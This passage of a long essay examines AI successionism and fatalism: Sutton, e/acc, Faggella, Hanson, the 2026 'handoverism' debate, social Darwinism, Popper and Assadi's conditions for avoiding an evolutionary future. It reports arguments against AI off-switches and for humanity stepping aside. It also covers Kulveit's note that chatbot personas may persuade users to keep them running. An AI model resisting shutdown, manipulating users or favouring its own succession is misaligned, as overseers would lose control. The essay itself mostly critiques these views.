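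Sutton accepts that some versions of succession could be bad, but he argues from "the point of view of the universe" that people should still think positively about it. Animals and people reproduce without understanding how their minds work, whereas designers can understand an artificial mind and change it. He considers this shift from replication to design one of the great stages of the universe, after dust, stars and life, and thinks humanity should be proud to have caused it. However, he also tells Patel that it is our choice whether to celebrate AIs as offspring or be horrified by them, which suggests that the history of the universe doesn't settle how we should see them.

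He also makes a moral argument that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. This is a reason to treat existing AIs well if they can suffer, but not a reason to create them, because choosing not to build a mind doesn't enslave anyone.

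Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose members want technology to advance faster. Its founding text, signed with the pseudonym Beff Jezos, starts from a physics result called the Jarzynski-Crooks theorem. As Kulveit quotes it, the text concludes that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy, and sets the goal of speeding up this process.

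The theorem is narrower than that. It compares a process with its reverse, and the ratio of their probabilities is e^(w/kT), where w is the energy wasted, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. A process that wastes ten times kT is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This helps explain why broken eggs stay broken, but it does not rank whole futures by how much energy they use. The physicist Jeremy England's work, which the text also cites, goes further, suggesting that matter steadily driven by an outside source of energy may settle into arrangements that absorb energy well. Even if that holds for life in general, it does not create a duty to speed the process up, just as nobody has a duty to spread a forest fire because it turns energy into entropy very quickly.

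Daniel Faggella, who hosts interviews about AI and what comes after humanity, is more selective about what should succeed us. *A Successor Must be Adaptive* describes his "worthy successor" series as a search for the kinds of intelligence that deserve to steer the future. Moravec had already written of a "worthy successor" in *The Age of Robots* (1993). David Shapiro, a former believer, sums up Faggella's argument in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. The duty comes from the successor's greater "potentia", which Shapiro understands as something like the spark of life.

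Faggella predicts that AI will carry life far beyond humanity. But calling some successors "worthy" implies that others would be unworthy, and the unworthy ones could win even if the prediction is right. Someone who takes the standard seriously therefore has good reason to want control over which AIs people build, and on that point is closer to the interventionists than to the fatalists.

### AIs as descendants

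In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson makes a separate argument, which does not require AIs to be wiser or happier than people.

He starts from the claim that evolution makes creatures wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He argues that human behaviour has depended more on culture than on DNA for at least ten thousand years, so whatever carries on a person's culture carries on most of that person's "genes" in a broad sense. Developers are giving AIs human tendencies such as friendship, humour and respect for law, and AIs will pass these on to the AIs they help to build. He concludes that future AIs are our descendants, and that they are not yet rivals because they don't exist yet. In his view, people who fear them are treating their own descendants with a wariness that evolved for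 rivals.

Hanson compares this to a proposal to keep everyone on Earth because people in space might one day outnumber and kill those who stayed. He thinks the proposal is a mistake, since people today would be the ancestors of both groups.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson insists that he means "descendants" literally. In the general theory of selection, a thing's descendants are later things that it causes to resemble it, including in their tendency to cause more such things. If someone kicks a pebble into other pebbles, the pebbles that move are technically descendants, though the line soon ends. Novels and the authors they influence are also descendants. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most features, most need support, do the least harm to other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AIs will do well by these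 criteria.

If pebbles can be descendants, then the fact that something is a descendant doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to sacrifice for it, and the moral argument has to rest on the list. Suppose one AI has absorbed all of human culture, including its cruelty, and will spread across the galaxy. Another has absorbed half as much, looks after people and will stay small. The first inherits more and spreads further, but most parents would rather leave the world to the second. Hanson could answer that a cruel AI harms other descendants, but so does an AI that displaces human children, who are descendants too.

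One of his readers objected that people care about particular people, and about humanity because its members share a way of experiencing the world, but rarely about descendants as such. Another pointed out that people care about biological children because of instinct and tradition, and that using the word more widely doesn't make people feel the same way about whatever else it covers.

Hanson's best reply is that he is trying to explain away a fear. If people's alarm about AI is only an inherited distrust of strangers, showing them that AIs are family should calm it. But a woman who thinks an AI might kill her children has a reason to fear it whether or not she counts it as family. Hanson also writes that natural selection doesn't favour partiality to one's own generation. It doesn't favour contraception either, and people who use contraception have done nothing wrong. He could add that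 such people will leave fewer descendants, but that is another prediction.

The argument also weakens with time. Hanson accepts that once Earth people and space people both exist, it might make sense to take sides. AI agents already work and compete alongside people, so treating them as unborn descendants will seem less apt with each more capable generation. He also allows some hostility from people who expect their own descendants to be less well suited to space, an exception that would cover nearly everyone with children if applied to AI.

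### The dispute of late 2026

On October 5, 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Émile Torres reproduces the post and some reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). The AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI read it similarly, and added that Musk had recently suggested that AI models deserve moral concern.

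The post measures humanity's success by what comes afterwards, but offers no argument for that standard. It doesn't say that people should disappear, and a bootloader usually stays on the machine after startup. The view is a striking change for Musk, who first took an interest in AI as a way to fight the successionism of Google's co-founder Larry Page, according to Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026).

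By then the press was using the word "successionist". In Vox, Sigal Samuel defined AI successionists as people who think that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that it is wrong to keep AIs down or even to align them with human values. The statistician Olle Häggström also wrote about the idea. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Samuel's definition and objects that the word obscures a larger group, the many people in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by independent machines but hope to become posthuman themselves by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds. Torres expects ordinary humans to die out in that future as well, because posthumans would have no use for them and would want their resources.

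The history of the idea partly supports this objection. A label that covers only independent machines leaves out Moravec's mind transfer and Sutton's augmented humans, both of which successionists themselves proposed. But Torres also calls the larger group "pro-extinctionist", which depends on a forecast of human extinction that most of the group would dispute. Someone who hopes that humans and posthumans can coexist may be naive about the outcome without wanting anyone to die out.

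In November, Teslo described a more resigned attitude. An employee of a large AI laboratory told her that a benevolent AI would end up ruling humanity permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he was more afraid that everyone would die. This makes him a fatalist rather than a successionist.

Teslo calls the plan to give AI control while humanity survives "handoverism", and she finds a more willing version in an essay by Scott Alexander. He would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. She doubts that anyone could establish this, and asks what role democracy and the consent of most people would have. Those are fair questions, but Alexander still requires alignment, unlike anyone who would accept whatever successor happens to win.

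She has little evidence of how common these attitudes are. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, and she relies on one unnamed employee, some published essays and remarks she overheard. She says that outright successionism doesn't seem common and that most people she met want humanity to survive. Even a few people with these attitudes could matter, though. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary, the writer Jasmine Sun argues that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may affect all of civilization.

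The term spread within days. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, credits the investor Bill Gurley with bringing it to a wider audience on November 16. Parekh argues for billions of AIs working for eight billion people instead of one or two AIs in charge. That would avoid a single ruler, but the many AIs would still compete, so the problem of selection would remain. By December 1 the debate had reached Time, where Will Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warned that key decisions across society could soon pass from humans to machines.

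### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but most of his essay is about why people adopt it. He treats ideas as things that vary, get copied and compete for room in people's minds. An idea can spread because it is true or useful, or because it relieves an uncomfortable conflict between other beliefs.

People who build AI have many such conflicts. They know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, yet they work to speed it up and want to think of themselves as good. They may grieve at the thought that machines will make human achievement obsolete. They have learned from history that technology usually improves life, and they don't want to end up on the losing side. Successionism eases all of these conflicts by letting builders see themselves as heroes, the loss as progress, and resistance as pointless. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among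 those who work closest to advanced AI.

Kulveit adds that AIs can now spread ideas too. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious and forms bonds with its users may persuade them to keep it running and share its messages. Companies work against this by training their assistants to seem harmless. He doesn't claim to know the net effect, but he thinks ideas about AI consciousness and rights will benefit.

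Kulveit supports this account with quotations, which show that the ideas exist but not why people hold them. A survey could test part of the account by measuring whether successionist views are more common among AI developers than among similar engineers in other fields, and whether people adopt them after they start working on AI. One reader complained that Kulveit was psychologizing his opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the spread of ideas of AI doom, and agreed that several examples would have been better than one.

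His explanation can't refute successionism, because a comforting belief may still be true. But it is awkward for successionists. If their view could win the competition among ideas by being soothing, then winning a competition is poor evidence of merit, for minds as well as ideas.

### Consciousness and consent

Survival doesn't prove merit, as critics of social Darwinism long ago argued about human societies. Careful successionists can accept this and say that they value what the successors would experience or achieve. They then have to show that the successors would experience anything. The astronomer Martin Rees makes this a condition in the title of his interview with Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Kulveit rejects flat denials that AIs could matter morally, but he warns that replacing humanity might destroy things of value that nobody yet understands.

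If people are unsure whether AI successors would be conscious, they could wait to find out. If successors could flourish for a billion years, a century of research would take up one ten-millionth of that time, while a mistake could lose all of it. A successionist can answer that competition won't allow the wait. This may be true, but it shows only that the world may hand over too early, and doesn't give anyone a reason to welcome the handover.

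Kulveit also points out that people could become much wiser, individually and collectively. A wiser humanity might someday choose a successor. He accuses successionists of moving from that modest claim to the much stronger claim that whatever succession happens by default would be good.

Most people have also never agreed to be succeeded by AI. Torres asserts that practically all of the 8.3 billion people alive oppose an AI takeover, but cites no survey. Kulveit argues more cautiously that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would require force or trickery. Sutton replied to Patel that most people have little influence anyway, even over nuclear weapons. He also thinks insisting that the future go one's own way is somewhat aggressive, because people with different plans will come into conflict.

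But people's lack of influence over nuclear weapons is something to complain about, and hardly a reason to exclude them from a larger decision. Building a successor is also a plan for everyone's future. Sutton comes close to conceding this later in the interview, when he says it is very important that change be voluntary and not imposed on people. By that standard, he could not welcome a succession that displaced people against their will, even if it was inevitable.

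### Predictions that help themselves come true

Believing that succession is inevitable can also help bring it about. Suppose ten developers would all prefer a world in which nobody builds a successor. If all ten stop, each gets a payoff of 10. A developer that continues gets 6 whatever the others do, and one that stops while any other continues gets 0. Each will stop only if it thinks the chance that all nine others will stop is above 60%. If everyone believes that succession is inevitable, everyone continues and the belief comes true. If each developer is instead 90% confident that all the others will stop, all ten stop.

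This is why remarks like the laboratory employee's matter even when they are sincere. He may be right that no single person can stop superintelligence, but each colleague who hears this has one more reason to expect the others to continue. Kulveit describes a similar effect from people's wish to be on the winning side. A frightening forecast can have the opposite effect, since it may persuade people to prevent what it describes. The belief most likely to fulfil itself is that the outcome is certain and welcome, because people who hold it see no hope of stopping the outcome and have no wish to. In a February 2026 talk, Sutton made both claims in one sentence, calling AI the "inevitable next big step" and concluding that people should embrace it.

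A fatalist can reply that this example understates the payoff for continuing alone. Suppose a developer that continues after all the others have stopped gets 12 instead of 6, because it has the whole market to itself. Continuing is then the better choice whatever it expects the others to do, so trust alone can't sustain the agreement. But with a penalty of 3 for continuing, each developer would stop if it thought the others were more than 75% likely to do so. In a race like that, people who want to prevent succession have to change the developers' payoffs as well as their beliefs about each other.

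## Social Darwinism and the critique of historical inevitability

Several well-known nineteenth-century writers, like successionists today, welcomed the result of a competition that they thought nobody could stop. Their subject was competition among human beings, and they concluded that governments should not shield the poor from it. This view is now called social Darwinism. Many countries ignored the advice, so there is more than a century of evidence about the results.

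### Spencer's proof of progress

In *Social Statics* (1851), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer tried to prove that humanity must become perfect, calling progress "not an accident, but a necessity." He argued that all evil comes from a poor fit between a creature and its conditions. Heavy use strengthens a faculty, as hammering enlarges a blacksmith's arm, and disuse weakens it. He concluded that every excess and deficiency must therefore disappear in time, and that people must end up fully suited to living together.

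Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* eight years later, and Spencer's mechanism mostly differed from his. Spencer assumed that children inherit traits their parents develop through use, an idea biologists have since rejected. But he also described something close to selection. He noted that predators remove the old and sickly from a herd, and he saw the same harsh kindness in human poverty, even in the hunger of a worker too ill to compete.

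This was the basis of Spencer's case against the poor law, the tax-funded relief of his day. He claimed that it let reckless people have more children at the expense of prudent ones. He thought it could not even reduce hunger, because the money that fed a pauper would otherwise have paid somebody's wages. He also believed that compulsory giving weakened sympathy, which people most needed to exercise. He opposed state schooling too, though mainly because he thought it wrong to tax one person to teach another's child.

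Liberty Matters' *Spencer on Poverty* (2014) argues that critics quote Spencer's two harshest passages but omit the defense of voluntary charity that follows each one. He supported such charity for victims of accidents and fraud, and even for spendthrifts who had learned from hardship. But it concedes that the cold tone was Spencer's own, and he did not soften with age. In *The Coming Slavery* (1884), he blamed both public and private agencies for multiplying "swarms of good-for-nothings".

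Spencer's opposition to poor laws fits awkwardly with his proof that progress is as certain as death, because if progress is certain, a poor law can't prevent it. He answered that relief could delay adaptation and undo some of it, so that people would have to suffer the same pains again. He therefore thought progress was inevitable but that people could choose how long it took, much as Mechanize's founders believe about automation.

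### Sumner's stream

William Graham Sumner, who taught sociology at Yale, gave the argument its best-known American form. In *The Challenge of Facts*, he argues that nature rewards the fittest, and that the only way to change the result is to take from those who have done better and give to those who have done worse. He concludes that societies must choose either liberty, inequality and the survival of the fittest together, or the opposites of all three.

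He opposed laws limiting the working day to eight hours because he thought they would stop an ambitious worker from saving. He also opposed poor laws. If idle parents could claim support for any number of children, he predicted, careful people would put off having families of their own to pay for those children. The idle would multiply until "universal destitution" forced everyone back to liberty and private property.

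In *The Absurd Effort to Make the World Over* (1894), Sumner argues that people must adjust to what they cannot control and learn to live with it, an early statement of the adaptive response. He has in mind the growth of large-scale industry, which brought strict discipline along with comforts that nobody wanted to give up. He compares reformers to a man trying to deflect a river, and adds that they are in the river themselves, so even their ideas come from it.

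Sumner allowed that human effort might slightly change the course of events over a long time, but he expected larger forces to have altered the problem by then. He listed great discoveries, inventions and "new reactions inside the social organism" among the things that do change that course. But people make discoveries, and a factory law is a reaction inside society. Sumner never explained why inventions could change the course of events while laws were only carried along by it.

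### A movement or a label

Historians disagree about whether social Darwinism was ever a movement. Richard Hofstadter made the term famous with *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944), which presented social Darwinism as a powerful creed among American conservatives. In 1979 Robert Bannister replied that the movement was largely a myth created by its opponents. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson later searched English-language academic journals and found that the term was rare before the 1940s, and that its early users did not apply it to Spencer or Sumner.

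Bagg (2017), in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, thinks critics later applied the name "social Darwinism" to theories that were not Darwinian in any meaningful sense. Other readers of Darwin reached the opposite political conclusions from those associated with social Darwinism. Sanchez (2019), in *Darwin's politics of selection*, gives the example of Peter Kropotkin, the Russian anarchist who found a case for mutual aid in evolution. Sanchez puts some of the blame for these opposing readings on Darwin, who stressed the social instincts but also accepted discouraging "lower" people from marrying.

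The label "social Darwinism" also covers two incompatible programmes. Spencer and Sumner wanted governments to leave selection alone, while supporters of forced sterilization wanted governments to do the selecting, which assumes that people can control the process. Only the first programme resembles fatalism about AI, and the objections to it apply whether or not it is called social Darwinism.

### Huxley's garden

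The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley had done more than anyone to defend Darwin in public, so he was an awkward opponent for people who claimed Darwin's authority. In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, he attacked the phrase "survival of the fittest" for suggesting that the fittest are the best, when they are only the best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he pointed out, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and microscopic algae. Evolution produced thieves and murderers as well as philanthropists, so people can't use it to decide which of them to imitate. He concluded that moral progress depends on combating the "cosmic process", his name for the course of nature, including the struggle for existence.

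He explained how in an introduction he added the next year. A few years earlier, somebody had walled off a patch of wild downland near his house, cleared it and planted a garden. Inside the wall, the gardener decided what would survive. If the gardener left, the wall would crumble, animals would get in, and within a century or two the native weeds would choke almost everything else.

Huxley did not think the garden could last forever. He expected old instincts to trouble people for as long as the world existed, and he warned that outsiders would destroy any society that gave up self-assertion altogether. But he saw no limit to how far organized intelligence might change the conditions of life, and he thought those changes might last longer than recorded history. He cited the dog as a precedent, since people had bred it from a relative of the wolf to guard their flocks.

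The Spectator objected that same year that evolution produces moral laws just as it produces a falcon's beak, so Huxley should have written "modifying" instead of "combating". The American philosopher John Dewey argued similarly in an 1898 essay, also called *Evolution and Ethics*, that the gardener is as much a part of nature as the weeds. They were right, but the gardener still has to remove the weeds. A regulator who fines dishonest sales agents is also part of the selection process, and the fine still changes which agents multiply.

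### From surviving to being good

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore made a more general objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define in terms of anything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he called denying this the "naturalistic fallacy" and found it in hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham as well as in evolutionary ethics.

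His test is whether people can seriously ask if more evolved conduct is good. They can, and they disagree about the answer, so "good" doesn't mean "more evolved". If it did, the question would be as empty as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. A theory of evolution can show at most that some conduct is more evolved, so anyone who calls that conduct better needs another premise.

Spencer also assumed that the harsh process would eventually produce more happiness, a premise Moore dealt with separately. Moore's objection therefore does less to refute Spencer than to move the dispute to whether that happiness arrives, which is partly a matter of fact.

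Robin Hanson defends a modern relative of these views in *Neo Social Darwinism*. He replies that Moore's objection applies equally to every concrete account of what is good. That is fair, since "good" doesn't mean "pleasant" either, and it leaves evolution in the same position as rival accounts, all of which need an argument. Hanson also says that thinking of morals as independent of evolution makes less sense once people see that every culture's morals came from cultural evolution. One of his readers answered that people also learned physics through cultural evolution, and that this doesn't make the truths of physics depend on it.

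### A century of welfare states

Governments did not take Sumner's advice. Germany introduced compulsory health insurance for workers in 1883, Britain began paying old-age pensions in 1909, and the United States created Social Security in 1935 and a national minimum wage in 1938. The eight-hour day became normal across the industrial world. Rich countries now spend about a fifth of their national income on pensions, health care and other benefits.

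The countries that took on these costs grew much richer and had fewer children per family, the reverse of what Sumner expected. They did so while competing with each other in trade and in two world wars. Germany adopted insurance early, and its industry overtook Britain's before 1914. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that insurance was a crippling burden, though it doesn't show that insurance helped.

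Sumner was more accurate about a larger change. He expected the abolition of private enterprise to waste capital and make everyone poor, and the Soviet Union, which came close to abolishing it, fell behind and collapsed in 1991. Competition may well limit what a society can do, but the limits turned out to be much wider than he thought, and an eight-hour day was well within them.

Many countries copied the welfare state, so it has succeeded by the standard of selection. This counts against Sumner's confidence about which societies would win, but does not settle whether selection acts on societies at all.

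A fatalist can answer that the contest has only just begun. Sumner dismissed the achievements of American democracy, arguing that "a century or two is a very short time" for political institutions. Whether a century is too short to reveal a disadvantage depends on the disadvantage's size. If a welfare state cut a country's annual growth from 3% to 2%, the penalty assumed earlier for open inquiry, its economy after a century would be 62% smaller than an otherwise identical rival's, which would be hard to overlook. If it cut growth only to 2.9%, the gap after a century would be about 9%, which a war or an oil discovery could easily hide, and would take a thousand years to reach 62%. The history of welfare states is therefore good evidence that they carry no large penalty, but it tells us almost nothing about whether they carry a small one.

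Generations may be a better measure than years, and a century is only about four human generations. In the firm whose sales agents reproduce weekly, exaggerators hold about 19% of the places after four generations. An observer who stopped there might think honesty was holding up well, but honest agents have lost most of their places by the twenty-fifth week. The comparison is rough, because countries can copy a law faster than people raise children, but it favours the fatalist. AI could also provide a harder test quite soon, since a rule that kept those agents honest for ten years would have survived more than 500 generations.

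However, anyone who dismisses a hundred years of welfare states as too short a period to count against Sumner must also dismiss the few decades of American industrial growth that he relied on heavily.

### Trends and laws

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, attacked the idea of historical inevitability in *The Poverty of Historicism*, first published as journal articles in 1944 and 1945. He used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its future. His main target was Marxism, but he also had fascism in mind. The Spanish edition, *La miseria del historicismo*, includes his account of an early reading of the paper. Karl Hilferding, a former student who spoke in the discussion at that reading, soon fell victim to the Gestapo.

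One of Popper's arguments relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes as a distinction between immutable laws and contingent trends. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, while a trend belongs to a particular time and place and lasts only as long as the circumstances that sustain it. Popper's example was population, which may grow for centuries and then stop growing within a decade without breaking any law. He thought historicists could not imagine the conditions under which their favourite trend would disappear.

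Sumner attributed the misery of the poor to a "constant tendency of population to outstrip the means of subsistence", which he treated as a law. But the tendency depended on conditions that changed within a few generations of his writing. As people became richer, women went to school, and contraception spread, birth rates fell in one country after another.

Popper's other argument, as presented in Mises Wire, concerns knowledge. The growth of knowledge influences history, but nobody can predict its future growth by rational methods, because anyone who could say exactly what scientists will discover next year would already have discovered it. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

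The middle step of Popper's argument is too strong if it covers every kind of forecast, because people can often foresee discoveries in outline, as the many simultaneous inventions suggest. Popper thought his argument ruled out only predictions that depend on new knowledge. An economist can still say what will happen if certain conditions hold. Hanson's forecast of emulated minds contains both kinds of claim. He was wrong about which technology would come first, but his argument about copying and wages doesn't depend on that.

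Much of the case for inevitable selection among AI agents depends on future knowledge in the same way. Anyone who says that no government will ever be able to supervise the copying of agents is predicting the limits of what people will learn about detecting hidden copies or checking what a computer is running. Interventionists can't predict this either, and new methods might make copies easier to hide. But the uncertainty weakens the fatalist's case more, because selection is inevitable only if no possible discovery could prevent it, while an attempt to intervene needs only a reasonable chance of success.

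### Selection as a mechanism

Fatalists have a good answer to the charge that they confuse a trend with a law, which is that selection is a law. Wherever variants leave different numbers of copies, their shares change. This was true of bacteria three billion years ago and will be true of future software, regardless of what people discover in the meantime.

Popper accepted that the evolution of life obeys many laws, including natural selection, but he thought the course it took was a single historical sequence and not itself a law. Similarly, gravity acts on water behind a dam just as it does on water in a river, so no one can predict from the law of gravity alone whether the valley below the dam will flood.

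In the sales firm, the same mechanism favoured exaggerators when there were no fines and honest agents when there were. The firm could also reserve ninety places for honest agents every week, whatever each kind earns. Selection between the two kinds would then stop, because earnings would no longer affect how many of each kind get copied. A forecast that ruthless agents will win therefore depends on both the mechanism and a claim about which conditions will hold, and Popper said that such conditions could change.

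Similarly, Bagg thinks it quite likely that Darwinian principles apply to human culture at some level of abstraction, but denies that this gives social scientists much reason to change what they do. The idea that a trait exists because it is adaptive helps biologists because they already know a few pressures that matter for most animals, such as finding food, escaping predators and attracting mates. Without that kind of knowledge, the idea explains very little. Researchers who want to know which AI agents will spread likewise have to study customers, owners, laws and hardware, whether or not they think in terms of selection.

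Sanchez adds that politics looks more like artificial selection than natural selection, since people consciously choose among the alternatives. Boudry and Friederich make the same point by comparing AI developers to dog breeders. The fatalist reply that someone will always escape this control is a prediction about how well people can enforce rules, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics of selection.

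### Hanson's defensible version

Hanson designs his version of social Darwinism to avoid most of these objections. *Neo Social Darwinism* starts from whatever a person already wants to promote long after death, and does not claim that survival is good. To promote that aim, the person must do something now that will either last or cause other things that last, and that will still serve the aim when the time comes. Natural selection is the main account of what lasts, so Hanson concludes that people should consult it.

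Someone might want an oak forest to be standing in 500 years. A law protecting the trees may not outlive the government that passed it. A religious order that teaches its children to tend the forest might do better, and selection influences which orders survive. Hanson adds that people who share an aim are the most likely to promote it, so producing more people like oneself is often a good strategy.

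This avoids Moore's objection, because the person chooses the aim and selection bears only on the means. When a reader asked for the moral argument, Hanson replied that it lay in the words "for most X that you want to promote". He also denies that his view obviously recommends war, racism or genocide. Aggressors risk retaliation, their victims might have made better allies, and a culture may gain by sticking to its principles even when it could profit from betraying them. He admits that he can't guarantee his view will never recommend such things.

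The advice is useless to someone who cares only about the near future. Hanson compares such a person to an addict who seeks pleasure now and will probably die within months. The comparison is unfair because the addict is ruining his own life, while a person who spends her effort on people alive today may be doing what she values.

A more serious objection is that the view comes to treat a means as an end, and Hanson concedes much of this. He writes that people are not very good at telling their most important means from their ultimate ends, so evolving well "will seem a lot like an ultimate end" to those who adopt his view.

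The forest example illustrates the harm that could do. Suppose the order can require every member to work on the trees one day a week. With this rule, few people will join and the order has a 40% chance of lasting 500 years, but if it lasts it will look after 1,000 hectares. Without the rule, it will attract more members and have a 90% chance of lasting, but it will look after only 100 hectares. The expected area protected is therefore 400 hectares with the rule and 90 without it, so Hanson's principle, correctly applied, favours keeping the rule. A leader who has come to think of survival as the goal will drop it, and her successors will face the same choice with fewer trees.

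The slide already appears in *Neo Social Darwinism*, where Hanson ends by calling it sensible to study how best to "participate in and promote" the Darwinian struggle for existence. His argument supports participating, since anyone with a long-range aim has to deal with competition, but it gives no general reason to promote the struggle. The founder of the forest order might do better to weaken it, for example by persuading rival landowners to sign a treaty. Elsewhere Hanson takes the further step deliberately, by proposing that groups value their own adaptive success directly.

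Without that step, the doctrine favors neither adapting nor intervening. Hanson compares it to supply and demand, which economists can use to argue for many different policies. Someone who wants to keep people in charge of AI agents can follow his advice exactly by asking which institutions last, which of them would still restrain agents in a century, and how to make other countries want to copy them.

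## Guive Assadi's three conditions for a chosen future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi names three things that might hold competition back: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and technology that makes defence much easier than attack. If none of them ever exists, he sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future. A fatalist who claims that selection is inevitable therefore has to show that each of the three either won't arise or wouldn't work, which makes Assadi's model a clear test of that claim.

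An evolutionary future is one that competition produces and that almost no one in charge before the competition changed things would have chosen. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says the later inhabitants of such a world will probably approve of it, since many arrangements work better when the participants like them. A compromise that leaves everyone half satisfied counts as a chosen future, and so does competition that people set up on purpose, as when firms compete for customers under laws meant to encourage it.

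Assadi describes two ways of arriving at an evolutionary future. If technology one day stops improving, whatever practices have the advantage at that point can spread everywhere and stay. Competition may also change what powerful actors want, so that anyone who later gains the ability to choose already has different values. He accepts that many disadvantageous practices survive today, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He argues that technology has recently changed too quickly for selection to eliminate them at any one stage.

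### World government

A government with a monopoly on force can forbid practices that would otherwise win. Bostrom made this case in *The Future of Human Evolution* in 2004. He imagined agents that enjoy love, games and conversation competing with agents that only work. He thought it hopeless to stop the second kind from ever arising, since some people would gladly give up leisure to get ahead. Society would instead have to change the incentives, for example by taxing the agents that only work and subsidizing the others.

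He argued that no local power could keep this up, because selection would start again among the powers. Suppose one country fines exaggeration, so the sales firm there employs only honest agents, who bring in 10 a week each, while a foreign rival employs only exaggerators, who bring in 12. If the firms start out equal and grow in proportion to what their agents earn, the honest firm has about a tenth of the market after twelve weeks. The country might foresee this and drop the fine before its firm loses anything. As Bostrom recognized, the argument works only if what people value lowers output, and the fine would cost the firm nothing if honesty won repeat customers.

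That is why he thought steering evolution would require a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes this as a world order that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that enough people enforce on one another. It could also be a permanent alliance of leading powers, so the term covers part of what Assadi calls multilateral coordination.

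Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not, because human societies have grown from bands to city-states to nations and global institutions. The international relations scholar Alexander Wendt has called a world government "inevitable", according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008). His claim conflicts with the fatalist's claim that selection is inevitable. But both claims project a trend, and Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the world. Even a world state that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time that Earth can support life, and Hanson would expect it to decay long before then.

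Countries could form a world government voluntarily, much as the American states replaced the weak Articles of Confederation with a stronger constitution. So far, global bodies lack the necessary power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold technical help from a country that seeks nuclear weapons, but it can't use force.

Conquest is the other route. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration, perhaps due to AI, could raise the share of the United States or China from 15% to 95%. If the new leader outgrew the rest of the world only by the same factor as Britain did, its share would be about 75% rather than 95%. Wealth may also not be enough for conquest. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and artillery make it very dangerous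 to attack.

Advanced AI could also help a world government last. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI system need not age, error correction could preserve its goals when it is copied, and its overseers could restore an earlier version if the goals drifted. A government that left enforcement to such systems might keep to its founders' aims for a very long time. But its engineers would first have to give the systems the goals they intended, because exact copying would also preserve any mistakes in those goals.

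### Coordination without a ruler

People often manage shared resources without a government, and Assadi takes an example from the economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting place and moved along one spot each day. A fisher who found someone else in his spot had a reason to object, so the system needed no police. Cheating by AI agents is harder to see, because a data centre running forbidden copies can look like any other.

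States face two further obstacles, which Assadi takes from the political scientist James Fearon's work on why countries fight when a deal would spare both sides the losses of war. Each side has secrets about its own strength, and neither can bind itself to keep a promise.

The second obstacle can lead to war, as in a dispute between two countries over 100 units of territory. They agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would leave each country 10 units worse off. The second can expect 30 units from fighting, so an offer of 40 looks attractive. But if the first country will use its 60 units to grow stronger and demand another 15, the second will end up with 25 and would do better to fight now. If the first country places 20 units with a neutral party and forfeits them if it makes a new demand, it would lose more than it gained by breaking the deal.

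Such deposits have a partial precedent. After the Iranian revolution, the United States and Iran set up a joint commission that settled their citizens' claims out of frozen Iranian assets. Assadi told Hear This Idea that he thought it had worked through more than 90% of them. American banks already held the money, which helped. Rivals in an AI race would have to find someone they both trusted to hold a much larger sum.

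Rivals could also build a "treaty bot" together, a robot that enforces an agreement between them. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not sabotaged it. The Underhanded C Contest, a 2015 programming competition, showed how hard that can be. Working with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the organizers asked for a program that would appear to check whether an object was a nuclear weapon by comparing its measurements with those of a trusted sample. The program also needed a hidden flaw that expert readers would miss. The winning entry changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a weapon. A country that planted such code could get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its warheads. A language that lets programmers prove what their code does might have prevented this trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand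 what they had proved.

Assadi is not convinced that advanced AIs will cooperate almost perfectly, as some writers expect, by showing each other their code and rewriting themselves so that they can't break a promise. If those AIs resemble today's neural networks, their code may be hardly more transparent to them than human brains are to us. He also thinks it is too early to assume that future technology will favour openness over deception.

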